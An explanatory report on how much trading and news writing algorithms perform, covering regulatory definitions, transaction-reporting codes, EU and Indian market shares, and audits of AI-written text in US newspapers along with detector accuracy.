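# How much trading and news writing is done by algorithms, and what that means for human oversight

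## What is handed to machines in trading and in news

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Banks, brokers and funds have traded this way for decades. Automated journalism is news text that a program produces, either by filling a template with data or by using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. News organisations first used automated text mainly for subjects where the information comes as figures, such as company earnings, sports results and earthquakes. LLMs have since extended it to almost anything that exists in writing.

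Trades and news items both go through a series of steps, and a firm can give some steps to a program and keep the rest for people. How much of the work machines do, and how well people can supervise it, depends on the step.

### The steps of a trade

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, divides trading into a pre-trade phase of research and planning, an execution phase in which orders are sent to the market, and a post-trade phase in which cash and securities change hands and supervisors receive records of the trades.

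A fund manager deciding whether to trade a company's shares starts with a signal, meaning any information that suggests the price will rise or fall. The manager may find it in the company's accounts, while a program may find it in price data, satellite images or a machine-readable news feed, which delivers news in coded form so that software can act on it directly. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry-led Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), describes a hypothetical currency dealer that uses LLMs to produce sentiment signals from news, central bank data and analysts' reports. Because LLMs are slow by market standards, the dealer keeps their output several steps away from any live price.

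The next step is the investment decision, which sets what to buy or sell and how much. The fund manager decides to buy 100,000 shares. Another fund might leave this step to a program that buys whenever a signal passes a threshold or restores a portfolio to fixed proportions once a month.

An order to buy 100,000 shares, sent all at once, would use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. The manager therefore passes it to a broker, whose execution algorithm splits this "parent" order into 500 "child" orders of 200 shares each and spreads them over the day. A common design aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the total value of the day's trades divided by the number of shares traded. To stay near that average, the algorithm sends more child orders when trading is heavy and fewer when it is light, so it needs a forecast of the day's volume. FMSB treats such an algorithm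 as a narrow use of AI if a trained model supplies only the forecasts and ordinary code splits and schedules the orders.

The manager decides what to buy and how much, and the execution algorithm determines only how to buy it. *FX execution algorithms contribute to market functioning but bring new challenges* (2020), a release from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly defines these algorithms as programs that buy or sell a predefined amount on a user's instructions.

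Each child order needs a venue, since the same share may trade in several places. A simple router only forwards the order. A smart order router may also change it, for instance by cancelling the unfilled part on one venue and entering it on another when prices move. At the venue, a matching program pairs buy orders with sell orders, and neither people nor software exercise discretion. The program follows published rules, typically matching the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest order first.

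The seller is often a market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Market makers can use automation at every stage of this work. In FMSB's sketch of a currency dealer, one group of models predicts prices, another compares the dealer's holdings with the risk it will accept, and a third estimates what a trade will cost. A pricing algorithm combines the results and adjusts the dealer's quotes. If the dealer holds more than it wants, the algorithm can lower both prices, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers. Automated checks apply limits on price, size and total position before the quotes reach the market.

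### What counts as algorithmic, and as high-frequency

EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a program automatically sets individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to start the order at all, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. The definition excludes software that only routes orders, confirms them or processes completed trades. The handbook of the FCA, the British regulator, defines *algorithmic trading* in nearly the same words.

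ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, interprets the words about human intervention. It counts trading as algorithmic even if a trader approves each order, because a program still set the parameters. It excludes programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. It also excludes simple routers, which choose only the venue, but includes smart routers that determine anything more.

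So the label covers both a desk where a person approves every order and a system that nobody has touched all day. Finextra's blog post *Don't be fooled by statistics* argues that if any automatic parameter is enough, then a stop order may qualify, and so may an "iceberg" order, which shows the market only part of its size. Almost all professional traders use some aid of this kind. This is one blogger's reading, but it follows the wording of the definition closely, and it is a reason to expect high figures from any count that relies on that definition.

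High-frequency trading (HFT) is the fast subset of algorithmic trading. EU law defines it by three features: infrastructure that cuts delay, such as a firm's own servers inside the exchange's data centre; a system that starts, routes or executes individual orders without a person; and a high rate of messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets the threshold for a high message rate at an average of at least two a second in any one instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue. Only messages for liquid instruments count, and generally only those a firm sends when trading with its own money. Two a second is about 61,000 messages in one share over a trading day of eight and a half hours. A busy market maker can easily exceed that, but the broker's 500 child orders fall far short of it and generally wouldn't count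 anyway, because they belong to a client.

The United States has no equivalent test. The Congressional Research Service briefing *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) describes HFT as a broad term without a precise legal or regulatory definition. Researchers who measure HFT there have to choose their own criteria, and two careful estimates may differ for that reason alone.

### The steps of a news item

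In 2014 the Los Angeles Times had a program that gathered the data on an earthquake, put them into a prewritten template and sent the draft to the copy desk, where a person proofread it.

Other newsrooms divide the work differently. They can choose stories by a standing rule, such as writing an article for every company that reports its earnings, or start with software that searches for patterns. Stefano Sorrentino, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes AI systems that search newsroom archives for such patterns. Software can easily gather facts from a database, but it is hard to automate phoning a witness. Columbia Journalism School's *Guide to Automated Journalism*, written with template programs in mind, says such software cannot ask questions, explain new phenomena or establish causes.

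Software can also help with fact-checking. Sorrentino mentions systems that flag possibly misleading passages for human fact-checkers to check. Headlines can be automated more fully, because a program can propose several versions and keep the one that draws the most readers. Publishing a draft directly instead of sending it to an editor's queue is a small technical change, but it has a large effect on oversight.

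News recommender systems handle distribution, using data about readers to select which items to show them and to raise click rates. Yeung (2024) gives Google News and Apple News as the best-known examples, and also describes a South China Morning Post project that groups readers by demographic, psychological and behavioural data. An article that a person wrote and a program ranked is not automated journalism, because the program did none of the writing, just as using a simple router does not make a trade algorithmic.

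Sorrentino notes that The Washington Post has an assistant for readers that retrieves material and generates an answer from it. Such assistants draft, publish and distribute an answer in a single step after the reader types a question, so no editor can read it first.

### Template text and language-model text

In *Automating the News*, Diakopoulos (2019) compares the simplest automated writing to the party game Mad Libs. A journalist writes sentences with gaps, and a program fills the gaps with numbers from a dataset, following rules that people wrote. An earthquake template might read "A magnitude [M] earthquake struck [D] miles from [place]", with a rule that adds the word "strong" when M is 6 or more. More advanced systems include some grammar rules, so that plurals and verb forms are correct.

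When news writing is automated, journalists write templates for events that have not happened yet instead of writing each article. Template writers have to imagine what the data could show and work out the logic for each variation, according to an article by Diakopoulos on State of Digital Publishing. If they miss a case, or if the data are wrong, the program produces a grammatical but false sentence, possibly in hundreds of places at once.

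van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, separate data-to-text systems, which put the contents of a database into words, from text-to-text systems such as summarisers. Templates belong to the data-to-text kind. LLMs can do both. An LLM builds its output a fragment at a time from statistical patterns in the text on which its developers trained it, so it can turn a press release, a transcript or a court filing into an article with no template at all. The price is that nobody has approved the sentences in advance. The same input may yield different wording on a second run, and the text may contain a fluent statement that has no basis in the source.

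An editor who reads a template and tests it on unusual data learns a good deal about every article it will produce, whereas reading fifty LLM articles gives the editor knowledge of those fifty and some idea of the error rate in the rest. The two methods can also be combined, for example when a template supplies the facts and an LLM rephrases them, and a reader may have no way to tell.

### Fixed rules, trained models and agents

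Trading and news use the same range of techniques, from fixed rules to trained models. With fixed rules, a person writes the conditions and the responses, such as buying if the price falls below 10 or printing "strong" if an earthquake's magnitude is 6 or more. With a trained model, people choose the data and the objective, and a fitting procedure sets the numbers that determine the model's output. FMSB places trading techniques on a spectrum from ordinary regressions, through machine learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward, to generative AI.

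An AI agent goes further by choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) describes how AI systems progressed from creating content on request, to reasoning through requests from late 2024, to chaining actions together on their own as agents. A trading agent might research a company, choose a position and place the orders. A newsroom agent might pick a topic, search for material, write the article and submit it.

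A more advanced technique does not necessarily give a machine more discretion. FMSB argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than from the technique. In its examples, an advanced model that forecasts trading volume for an execution algorithm has very little power, while a simple rule that selects venues can act on a huge number of orders in a day.

FMSB reported in February 2026 that no AI in its members' trading systems ran without human supervision. AFM wrote in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and typically remained subject to approvals that people had designed. In June, Breeden said that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She relied on the FMSB review, so her statement is not independent evidence, and FMSB based its account on conversations with member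 firms, which would be subject to any stricter rules.

ESMA, however, notes that some firms use advanced AI to generate signals that conventional trading software then acts on, often with no human intervention. Both accounts can be true, because a person may supervise a system and be able to stop it without having approved any of its orders.

### Oversight before, during and after

Before a program runs, people oversee it by designing it, testing it and setting its limits. In trading, these limits are pre-trade controls, automatic checks that work faster than any person could and can stop an order before it reaches the market. A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price, and other controls cap the size of an order or the number of messages. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold and let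 the order through if the trader confirms it.

What a limit applies to can matter more than how strict it is. Suppose the broker in the example caps any single order at 1,000 shares, so every child order of 200 shares passes. If a fault made the algorithm loop and send 5,000 child orders instead of 500, each would still pass, and the fund would own a million shares. ESMA therefore wants limits on the parent order and the running total as well as on each child order. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations, each harmless on its own, can add up to a program that behaves differently from the one people tested.

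Oversight during an action lets a person step in while the program works. The strictest form is a human in the loop, who must approve each action before it takes effect, as when a trader releases each order or an editor reads each draft. In a looser form, people watch alerts and can use a kill switch, which cancels a program's open orders and stops it from sending more. The fund manager can sensibly approve one parent order, but nobody can give real thought to each of 500 child orders or a market maker's thousands of quote changes. Breeden considers it unlikely to be realistic to have a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent.

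Oversight after an action means reviewing records and results, such as trading logs, yearly validations and newspaper corrections. FMSB puts much weight on this for models that nobody can fully explain. Even if no one knows why a model forecast a certain price, people can compare the forecast with the price that followed. This argument is sound for forecasts, which can soon be checked against market prices. News articles have no equivalent check, so a false sentence stays in place until someone who knows better reads it.

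Reading a sample of automated articles provides partial oversight. At RADAR, a British agency that produces local stories from public data, a journalist reads a sample of the articles as the first of three quality checks. Sampling works better for articles built from templates, whose errors tend to repeat, than for LLM text, where one article in a thousand may contain an error found in no other.

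### Shares and denominators

The percentage of trading or news writing done by machines depends on the numerator, which is what someone counts as the machines' work, and the denominator, which is the total they divide it by. The fund manager's purchase shows how much both matter. Assume that each of the 500 child orders leads to one trade of 200 shares, and that the seller is always the same automated market maker, a high-frequency firm.

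| What is being measured | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic execution | 200,000 shares (100,000 bought, 100,000 sold) | 200,000 shares, counting both sides | 100% |
| Algorithmic investment decisions | 100,000 shares sold | 200,000 shares, counting both sides | 50% |
| HFT, by sides of the trade | 100,000 shares sold | 200,000 shares, counting both sides | 50% |
| HFT, by trades in which it took part | 500 trades | 500 trades | 100% |

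All four figures correctly describe the same purchase. Counting messages would give another figure. If the market maker sent 10,000 quotes and cancellations during these sales and the broker sent its 500 child orders, HFT would account for 10,000 of the 10,500 messages, or 95%.

The 50% for investment decisions also depends on what counts as a decision. The market maker's program "decided" to sell only in the sense that it posted an offer and accepted whichever buyer came. If a decision requires a view about what the company is worth, only the fund manager made one, and the machine share is zero.

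The machine share of news also depends on what is counted. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 articles in a day. A template program produces 600 of them at 100 words each, and reporters write the other 400 at 800 words each. The machine share is 60% by articles, but about 16% by words (60,000 out of 380,000). If each template article has 50 readers and each reporter's article has 2,000, the machine share of reading is under 4% (30,000 out of 830,000). And if the 600 are local versions of a single story about crime figures, while the reporters' articles each cover a different story, the program accounts for one story in 401.

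Many articles are now written by both a reporter and an LLM, but these calculations count each article as the work of one or the other. A reporter may rewrite an LLM's draft, or write the article and leave the headline and summary to the LLM. Anyone counting has to decide how much machine work makes an article machine-written.

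## Order and trade records: how much trading is algorithmic

Exchanges and brokers record every order and trade. If the records show whether a program or a person placed each order, anyone with access to them can calculate how much of the trading is algorithmic. Some records include a code for this. When they don't, researchers infer it from other signs, such as which firm sent the order, whether the firm's servers are inside the exchange's data centre, and how quickly it cancels orders.

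### Codes for people and algorithms

Investment firms in the EU must report the trades they execute to a regulator. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out the report's contents, including two fields on who or what made the decisions. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm in the firm that decided to buy or sell a particular instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that chose the venue, picked another firm to pass the order to, or set any other condition of the execution. The firm gives each algorithm its own code and must use that code consistently, whatever the algorithm trades. Britain kept these rules after it left the EU.

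The Commission wanted the codes for investigating market abuse by people or algorithms. They also help measure automation, because they separate the investment decision from the execution. But the rules for filling in the fields affect what a count of the codes would mean.

Field 57 applies only when a firm makes the investment decision, either for itself or for a client who has given it discretion. When the fund manager in the earlier example tells a broker to buy 100,000 shares, the broker makes no investment decision, so it leaves field 57 blank and puts its execution algorithm's code in field 59. The market maker that sells the shares is trading with its own money. Reporting guidance carried by Better Regulation, a regulatory information service, treats such a firm as making an investment decision because its own money is at risk. The firm must fill in field 57, with one exception for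 orders passed between firms. So if a program posted the market maker's offer, the sale counts as an algorithm's investment decision.

Field 59 also allows only one answer. A trader may choose an execution algorithm and give it a deadline, then leave the rest to the algorithm. The firm then decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Two firms with identical trading desks could therefore report differently, one naming its traders and the other its algorithms.

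If a client or another outsider made the execution decision, the firm enters "NORE" in field 59, according to the guidance on Better Regulation. This code shows only that the decision came from outside the firm, and the client may well have used a program. In a worked example from ESMA, one chain of trading involving two firms produces three reports. Field 59 identifies a person or algorithm at the first firm in one report, identifies the second firm's execution algorithm in another, and contains NORE in the third. Anyone who added up the reports without matching them would count the same shares more than once, under different headings.

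Transaction reports also leave out orders that never led to a trade. Order records cover these orders, and the FCA's *ANNEX II Content and format of order records* includes a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

Britain is now simplifying its transaction reporting system, as the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) describes. The Trade's *FCA transaction reporting overhaul to slash costs by more than £100m* says the new rules take effect on 3 April 2028. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) explains that trading venues will be able to enter a new code, "NPEX", when a natural person made the investment or execution decision, without identifying that person. This would not affect a count of algorithmic trading, which depends only on whether the decision-maker was a person.

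### Recognising high-frequency firms by other signs

Researchers without such codes need another way to identify high-frequency trading. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), written for ESMA, compared several methods using orders and trades in 100 shares on 12 European venues in May 2013. The data included about 456 million messages and 10.5 million trades.

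The simplest method is to list the high-frequency firms. The researchers checked company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, consulted supervisors in some cases, and labelled 20 of 394 trading groups as high-frequency firms. They counted all trading by those 20 groups, and only those groups, as HFT. This overcounts a little, because a high-frequency firm may also trade slowly, but it undercounts more, because it misses the high-frequency desks of investment banks and may miss high-frequency firms that reach an exchange through a broker's membership. The Spanish exchange had no high-frequency firms among its direct members that month, so its HFT share was zero by this method, compared with 32% by a method based on the speed of orders.

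Firms pay for co-location, the placing of their servers inside the exchange's data centre, to trade faster. Brokers also do this to get good prices for their clients, so counting all trading by co-located firms as HFT gives too high a figure. Counting only the trades these firms make with their own money would be more accurate, but Bouveret and colleagues could not do this because the venues did not label such trades consistently enough.

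They also looked at the lifetime of orders, the time until a trader changes or cancels an order. The shortest-lived 40% of orders lasted less than 0.2 seconds at the listed high-frequency firms and up to 5 seconds at investment banks. The researchers counted all of a firm's trading in a share as HFT if the fastest tenth of its changes and cancellations in that share took less than 100 milliseconds.

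The lifetime rule includes the banks' fast desks, and it can class a firm as high-frequency in one share but not in another. However, it applies to a whole banking group, so a bank's slow orders for clients count as HFT if another desk in the group is fast enough. The result also depends heavily on the time limit, which has no natural value. HFT made up 37% of the value traded with a limit of 50 milliseconds and 60% with a limit of 500 milliseconds.

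Some regulators have used the ratio of orders to trades instead. In a 2012 report, Canada's picked out the traders with the highest ratios. A market maker that keeps updating its quotes has a high ratio, but so does a slow program that revises an order every ten minutes and rarely trades. The method also misses fast strategies that need few orders. The ratio varied widely even among the listed high-frequency firms in the European data, from about 3 or less for a quarter of them to about 64 or more for another quarter.

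Another method is to look for firms that trade a lot but hold very little at any time. This finds market makers, but it works less well for a firm that holds shares against an opposite position in futures, because the share records show the shares and not the futures.

All of these methods look for HFT, and they can miss most other algorithmic trading, such as an execution algorithm that spends a day buying shares for a pension fund.

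### Shares of trading in the EU

When Bouveret and colleagues identified HFT by a list of firms, it made up 24% of the value of trading in their sample, 30% of trades and 58% of orders. When they identified it by the lifetime of orders, it made up 43% of value, 49% of trades and 76% of orders. High-frequency firms trade in smaller amounts than others and send more orders for each trade, so their share is lowest by value and highest by orders.

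The gap between 24% and 43% comes mostly from investment banks, which contributed 22 of the 43 percentage points. The listed high-frequency firms contributed 19 and other firms 2. The listed firms traded 24% of the value in total, so about a fifth of their trading was too slow to count under the lifetime rule.

The researchers treat the list as a lower bound and the lifetime rule as a likely upper bound. That is reasonable for the sample as a whole, but not for the Italian exchange, where the list gave 25% and the lifetime rule 20%. HFT made up between 21% and 32% of trading by value on the London Stock Exchange, and between 40% and 60% on BATS, a newer competitor. It was more common in the shares of large companies than small ones.

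These figures are more than thirteen years old. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) gives later figures from 52 venues in 24 countries. The venues supplied quarterly totals for 2018 and 2019, split into HFT, other algorithmic trading and non-algorithmic trading. HFT accounted for about 60% of trading in shares and 50% to 70% of order volume.

HFT may have grown as a proportion of share trading, but the rise from 24% to 60% in six years does not show by how much, because the two figures were measured differently. The 24% comes from a list that leaves out the banks, and the 60% comes from the venues' own classification, after the EU had introduced a legal definition of HFT. The earlier 43% is a closer comparison because it includes the banks, but the shares and venues still differ, and a limit of 500 milliseconds would have given 60% in 2013 as well.

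ESMA found a very different pattern in bonds. People did almost all the trading until the middle of 2019, but in the third quarter algorithmic trading other than HFT reached about 80%. The jump could reflect a change in how venues classified or reported trades, and a single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Bonds had hardly any HFT, which ESMA suggests is because they are less liquid.

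Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share or an interest rate. At the end of 2019, about 70% of derivatives trades were still non-algorithmic, but most orders came from algorithmic firms, particularly high-frequency traders. ESMA attributes this difference to market makers constantly updating their quotes, most of which never lead to a trade.

ESMA also asked national regulators how many firms had notified them that they trade algorithmically. Between 42% and 60% of members had done so on the largest venues, but fewer than 10% had on some regional exchanges. Each firm counts once, however much it trades. The notifications also leave out clients who send orders through a member's connection, since only members have to notify.

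More recently, ESMA (2026) used transaction reports from 2022 to 2025 to examine where and how shares trade. Trading on order books remained at about 75% to 80% of volume. However, *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* (Sikder, 2026) reports a shift from continuous trading on public order books towards closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and systematic internalisers (firms that trade with clients from their own accounts).

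The HFT figures cover only the venues that supplied data. Suppose HFT makes up 60% of trading on those venues, and they handle 80% of all trading. If there is no HFT anywhere else, its share of all trading is 48%. That share could fall further if trading moved away from those venues, even if HFT still made up 60% of the trading on them.

### Shares of trading on India's National Stock Exchange

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) reports the algorithmic share of its trading in its monthly review, *Market Pulse* (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026). In the cash market, where investors buy and sell the shares themselves, that share was 57% by value in April to June 2026, up from 39% in the year to March 2015, 51% in the year to March 2020 and 55% in each of the years to March 2025 and March 2026.

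Business Standard's *Trading with machine*, an editorial based on NSE data, puts the algorithmic share at about 54% at the end of February 2025. It describes the cash market as the only segment where people still traded most of the value until 2023–24. This is hard to reconcile with the exchange's figure of 51% for the year to March 2020, unless the algorithmic share fell below half afterwards or the exchange has since revised its figures.

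Algorithms have a larger share of trading in equity derivatives. In April to June 2026 they accounted for 70% of futures trading and 60% of options trading, with options measured by premium, the price the buyer pays. By notional value, the value of the shares or index that a contract covers, they accounted for 66% of all equity derivatives trading. Options made up more than 99% of that notional total, so algorithms' share of options alone was also about 66%. That is about six percentage points higher than their share by premium, evidently because algorithms trade options that are cheaper for the value they cover than the ones other traders choose.

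The algorithmic share sometimes falls. In equity derivatives as a whole, it fell from 70% in the year to March 2025 to 66% in the following year, and stayed there in April to June 2026. In share index futures, the share of trading from co-located servers fell from 42.7% in the year to March 2026 to 39.3% in the following quarter. Patnaik and colleagues suggest that a change in the securities transaction tax, which raised the cost of trading, may partly explain this.

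Using co-location to estimate all algorithmic trading in India gives too low a figure, although the same method gives too high a figure for HFT. According to NSE, co-located servers accounted for a record 43% of cash trading in April to June 2026, but the algorithmic share was 57%, so at least 14 percentage points of algorithmic trading must have reached the exchange by other routes. In futures, the difference between the two shares was about 21 points.

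Brokers' trading for their own accounts made up 33.9% of cash turnover in the same quarter. Even if algorithms did all of it, at least 23 of the 57 percentage points came from other accounts. Some of this probably came from execution algorithms filling orders for funds that had already decided what to buy. But NSE counts foreign investors separately, and that category may include firms that run trading programs with their own money, so the figures do not show how much was execution alone.

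Investors can place orders themselves without a dealer or an algorithm. Mampatta (2026), in *On the way out?*, reports that systems operated by dealers fell from more than 60% of NSE's cash turnover in the year to March 2015 to about 25% in the year to March 2026. Algorithms replaced only part of that lost share. Over the same period, the algorithmic share rose by 16 percentage points, while orders from mobile phones, which investors decide on and place themselves, rose from about 1% of turnover to 21%.

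All the Indian percentages are by value, so they mostly reflect a few large accounts. In June 2026, 0.3% of active investors accounted for 79.5% of cash turnover. The 57% figure could therefore be true even if the great majority of investors never use an algorithm.

### Why there is no single global share

The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Market and date | What counts | Unit | Share | Method | Source |
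|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU shares, May 2013 | HFT | Value | 24% | List of firms | Bouveret and colleagues |
| EU shares, May 2013 | HFT | Value | 43% | Lifetime of orders | Bouveret and colleagues |
| EU shares, May 2013 | HFT | Orders | 58% to 76% | Both methods | Bouveret and colleagues |
| EU shares, 2018–2019 | HFT | Trading | About 60% | Data from venues | ESMA |
| EU bonds, July–September 2019 | Algorithmic, without HFT | Trading | About 80% | Data from venues | ESMA |
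| EU derivatives, October–December 2019 | All algorithmic | Trades | About 30% | Data from venues | ESMA |
| NSE cash market, April–June 2026 | All algorithmic | Value | 57% | Exchange's own split | Patnaik and colleagues |
| NSE equity futures, April–June 2026 | All algorithmic | Value | 70% | Exchange's own split | Patnaik and colleagues |
| NSE equity options, April–June 2026 | All algorithmic | Premium | 60% | Exchange's own split | Patnaik and colleagues |

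Only the three NSE figures share a date and a method, but their average depends heavily on how each market is weighted. Markets are normally weighted by turnover. In April to June 2026, NSE's cash turnover was about 82 trillion rupees, and the notional value of its equity derivatives turnover was about 15,045 trillion rupees. On that basis, the cash market would get about half a percent of the weight. It would be equally valid to weight options by premium, which would raise the cash market's share to about 38%.

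ESMA's 60% for EU shares leaves out some algorithmic trading, which ESMA counted separately. The total algorithmic share in the EU must therefore be higher, and the 60% cannot be compared directly with the 57% for Indian shares. The figures range in date from 2013 to 2026. A global average would also need figures on the same basis for the United States and China, and for currencies and government bonds. Surveys in which investors estimate how much they trade through algorithms cannot fill these gaps, because they cover only the investors who answer.

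These shares also don't measure how many investment decisions machines make. A regulator could help separate those decisions from execution by publishing totals for each of fields 57 and 59 in the EU's transaction reports and explaining how it had treated market makers.

The claim that 60% to 75% of US share volume is algorithmic is often repeated without a date or any indication of whether it covers HFT alone or every order for which a program set the timing or price. Choices of this kind moved the HFT share from 24% to 76% in a single month of European data. ESMA's 60% for EU shares does not support the US claim, because it comes from different markets and leaves out slower algorithms. If "algorithmic" has the broad meaning it has in EU law, even 75% could be too low. Without the original count and its definition, the range is an unverified estimate.

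## Audits of published text: how much news is machine-written

Unlike transaction reports, news articles carry no codes showing whether a person or an algorithm was responsible, and a byline doesn't prove that the named reporter wrote the article. Researchers therefore have to judge how much news is machine-written from the text itself, usually with an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage.

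A detector gives each text a score and flags it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the percentage of human-written texts it flags, and its detection rate is the percentage of AI-written texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

### American newspapers in the summer of 2025

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles. About twice a week, their program downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed. The sample therefore excludes print-only papers and sites without feeds, and the cap underrepresents the busiest sites.

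The researchers ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores a text in segments and then labels the whole as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, so 17,059 articles (9.1%) showed some sign of AI. A mixed label means some segments look human and others don't. It can't show whether a reporter polished a few paragraphs with an LLM or an LLM wrote most of the piece.

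Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 had 1.7% of their articles flagged, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers. Circulation figures, mostly from 2019, were available for only about 55% of the articles. The gap shrinks if each newspaper counts equally, with averages of 8.5% at small papers and 5.0% at the only 24 large ones. The medians are closer still, at 2.9% and 1.8%, and a rank-based test found no significant difference. So the typical small paper is not very different from the typical large one, but some small papers use AI for much of what they publish.

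Ownership explains some of this. More than 15% of articles were flagged at the local newspaper chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, compared with under 1% at Hearst. Weather had the highest average AI score of any topic, at 27.7%, and war and conflict had one of the lowest, at 4.3%. But weather made up less than 1% of the sample, so it added only about 0.2 percentage points to the total of 9.1%.

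Articles in languages other than English had a higher share, 31% against 8%, and most of them were in Spanish. Newsrooms may be machine-translating human-written English stories, with the detector reacting to the translation. Russell and colleagues tested this by having an LLM translate 300 articles into 12 languages. Of the 100 that Pangram had labelled human-written in English, it flagged 4 after translation into Spanish, 10 in Vietnamese and 28 in Japanese. Four in a hundred is too few to explain 31%, so Spanish-language outlets probably do use LLMs for more than translation. The 31% figure is still less reliable than the English one because, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out, the documentation for a later version of Pangram puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

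The audit counts published items, so a story that ten papers carry counts ten times. About 9% of the sample were exact or close copies, many from the Associated Press news agency. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact copies and 14.3% of the close copies as AI-generated. The difference would be consistent with papers using an LLM to reword shared stories, but the researchers did not test this.

### Opinion pages

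The same team examined 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same three papers, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio ranged from 1.6 at The New York Times to 10.1 at The Washington Post.

Most writers with flagged articles were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists had less than 0.5% of their articles flagged. Outside contributors submit finished text, which a newspaper's rules for its own reporters may not cover. Over the whole period, Pangram labelled only 0.11% of opinion articles fully AI-generated. It labelled the great majority of flagged pieces mixed, which could mean anything from light editing to several generated paragraphs.

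### Disclosure and factual errors

Russell and colleagues checked whether 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, disclosed the use of AI. Seven did. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI use, two had a policy banning it, and the researchers found no policy at the other 186. The abstract of the conference version, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), reports an earlier check, with five disclosures in 100 articles. According to Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*, those disclosures were all on weather forecasts, air-quality alerts and similar items.

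In a closing note to a weather story, the Pennsylvania site PennLive disclosed that generative AI had produced the first draft and that staff had reviewed and edited it (Tobitt, 2025, *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*). From a simple note like this, readers also learn about human oversight, which no detector can measure.

The researchers then checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. One article said that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure was 19%. Another, about a public meeting, contained quotations that were not in the transcript. A third, on the history of the newspaper that published it, said the paper was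 printed five days a week, when it was printed twice a week.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the LLM. The two groups were not matched by newspaper or topic, and a paper with few editors may make more mistakes whoever writes the draft. The sample also left out mixed articles, where a reporter may have corrected the machine's text. The findings do show that checks before publication often failed, because all 41 articles had already been published.

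### How accurate the detector is

Two of the audit's eight authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. The company has commercial reasons to want both a striking result and a reputation for accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram recently raised $9 million and has a deal with NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. Pangram's own false positive rate of 0.001% on news therefore needs independent confirmation.

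*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram with three other detectors. BFI's 2025 brief on the paper describes a test on 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, in which Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. Russell and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of 0.08% from this work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. That result is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would have about a one in seven chance of flagging none of the 200 human texts.

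A larger test used 5,029 newspaper opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with LLMs. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.10%, with "mixed" labels counted as flags. That matters because *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a much higher false-positive rate on old student essays once "mixed" counted as AI use. However, all the newspaper articles came from three national papers, and the detector might wrongly flag club notices and rewritten press releases in a local weekly more often.

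In the audit's one check on reporters outside that group, the researchers collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters, nearly all veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles in the summer sample. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT's release, but 40% of those from 2025. An unusual personal style is therefore unlikely to explain the flags.

Missed AI text may be the bigger problem. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers, but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts that an LLM had rewritten, depending on the field. Abstracts are short and are not news, but rewriting human text with an LLM is close to what a reporter does when asking one to tidy up a draft, and it leaves fewer traces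 than generating text from a prompt.

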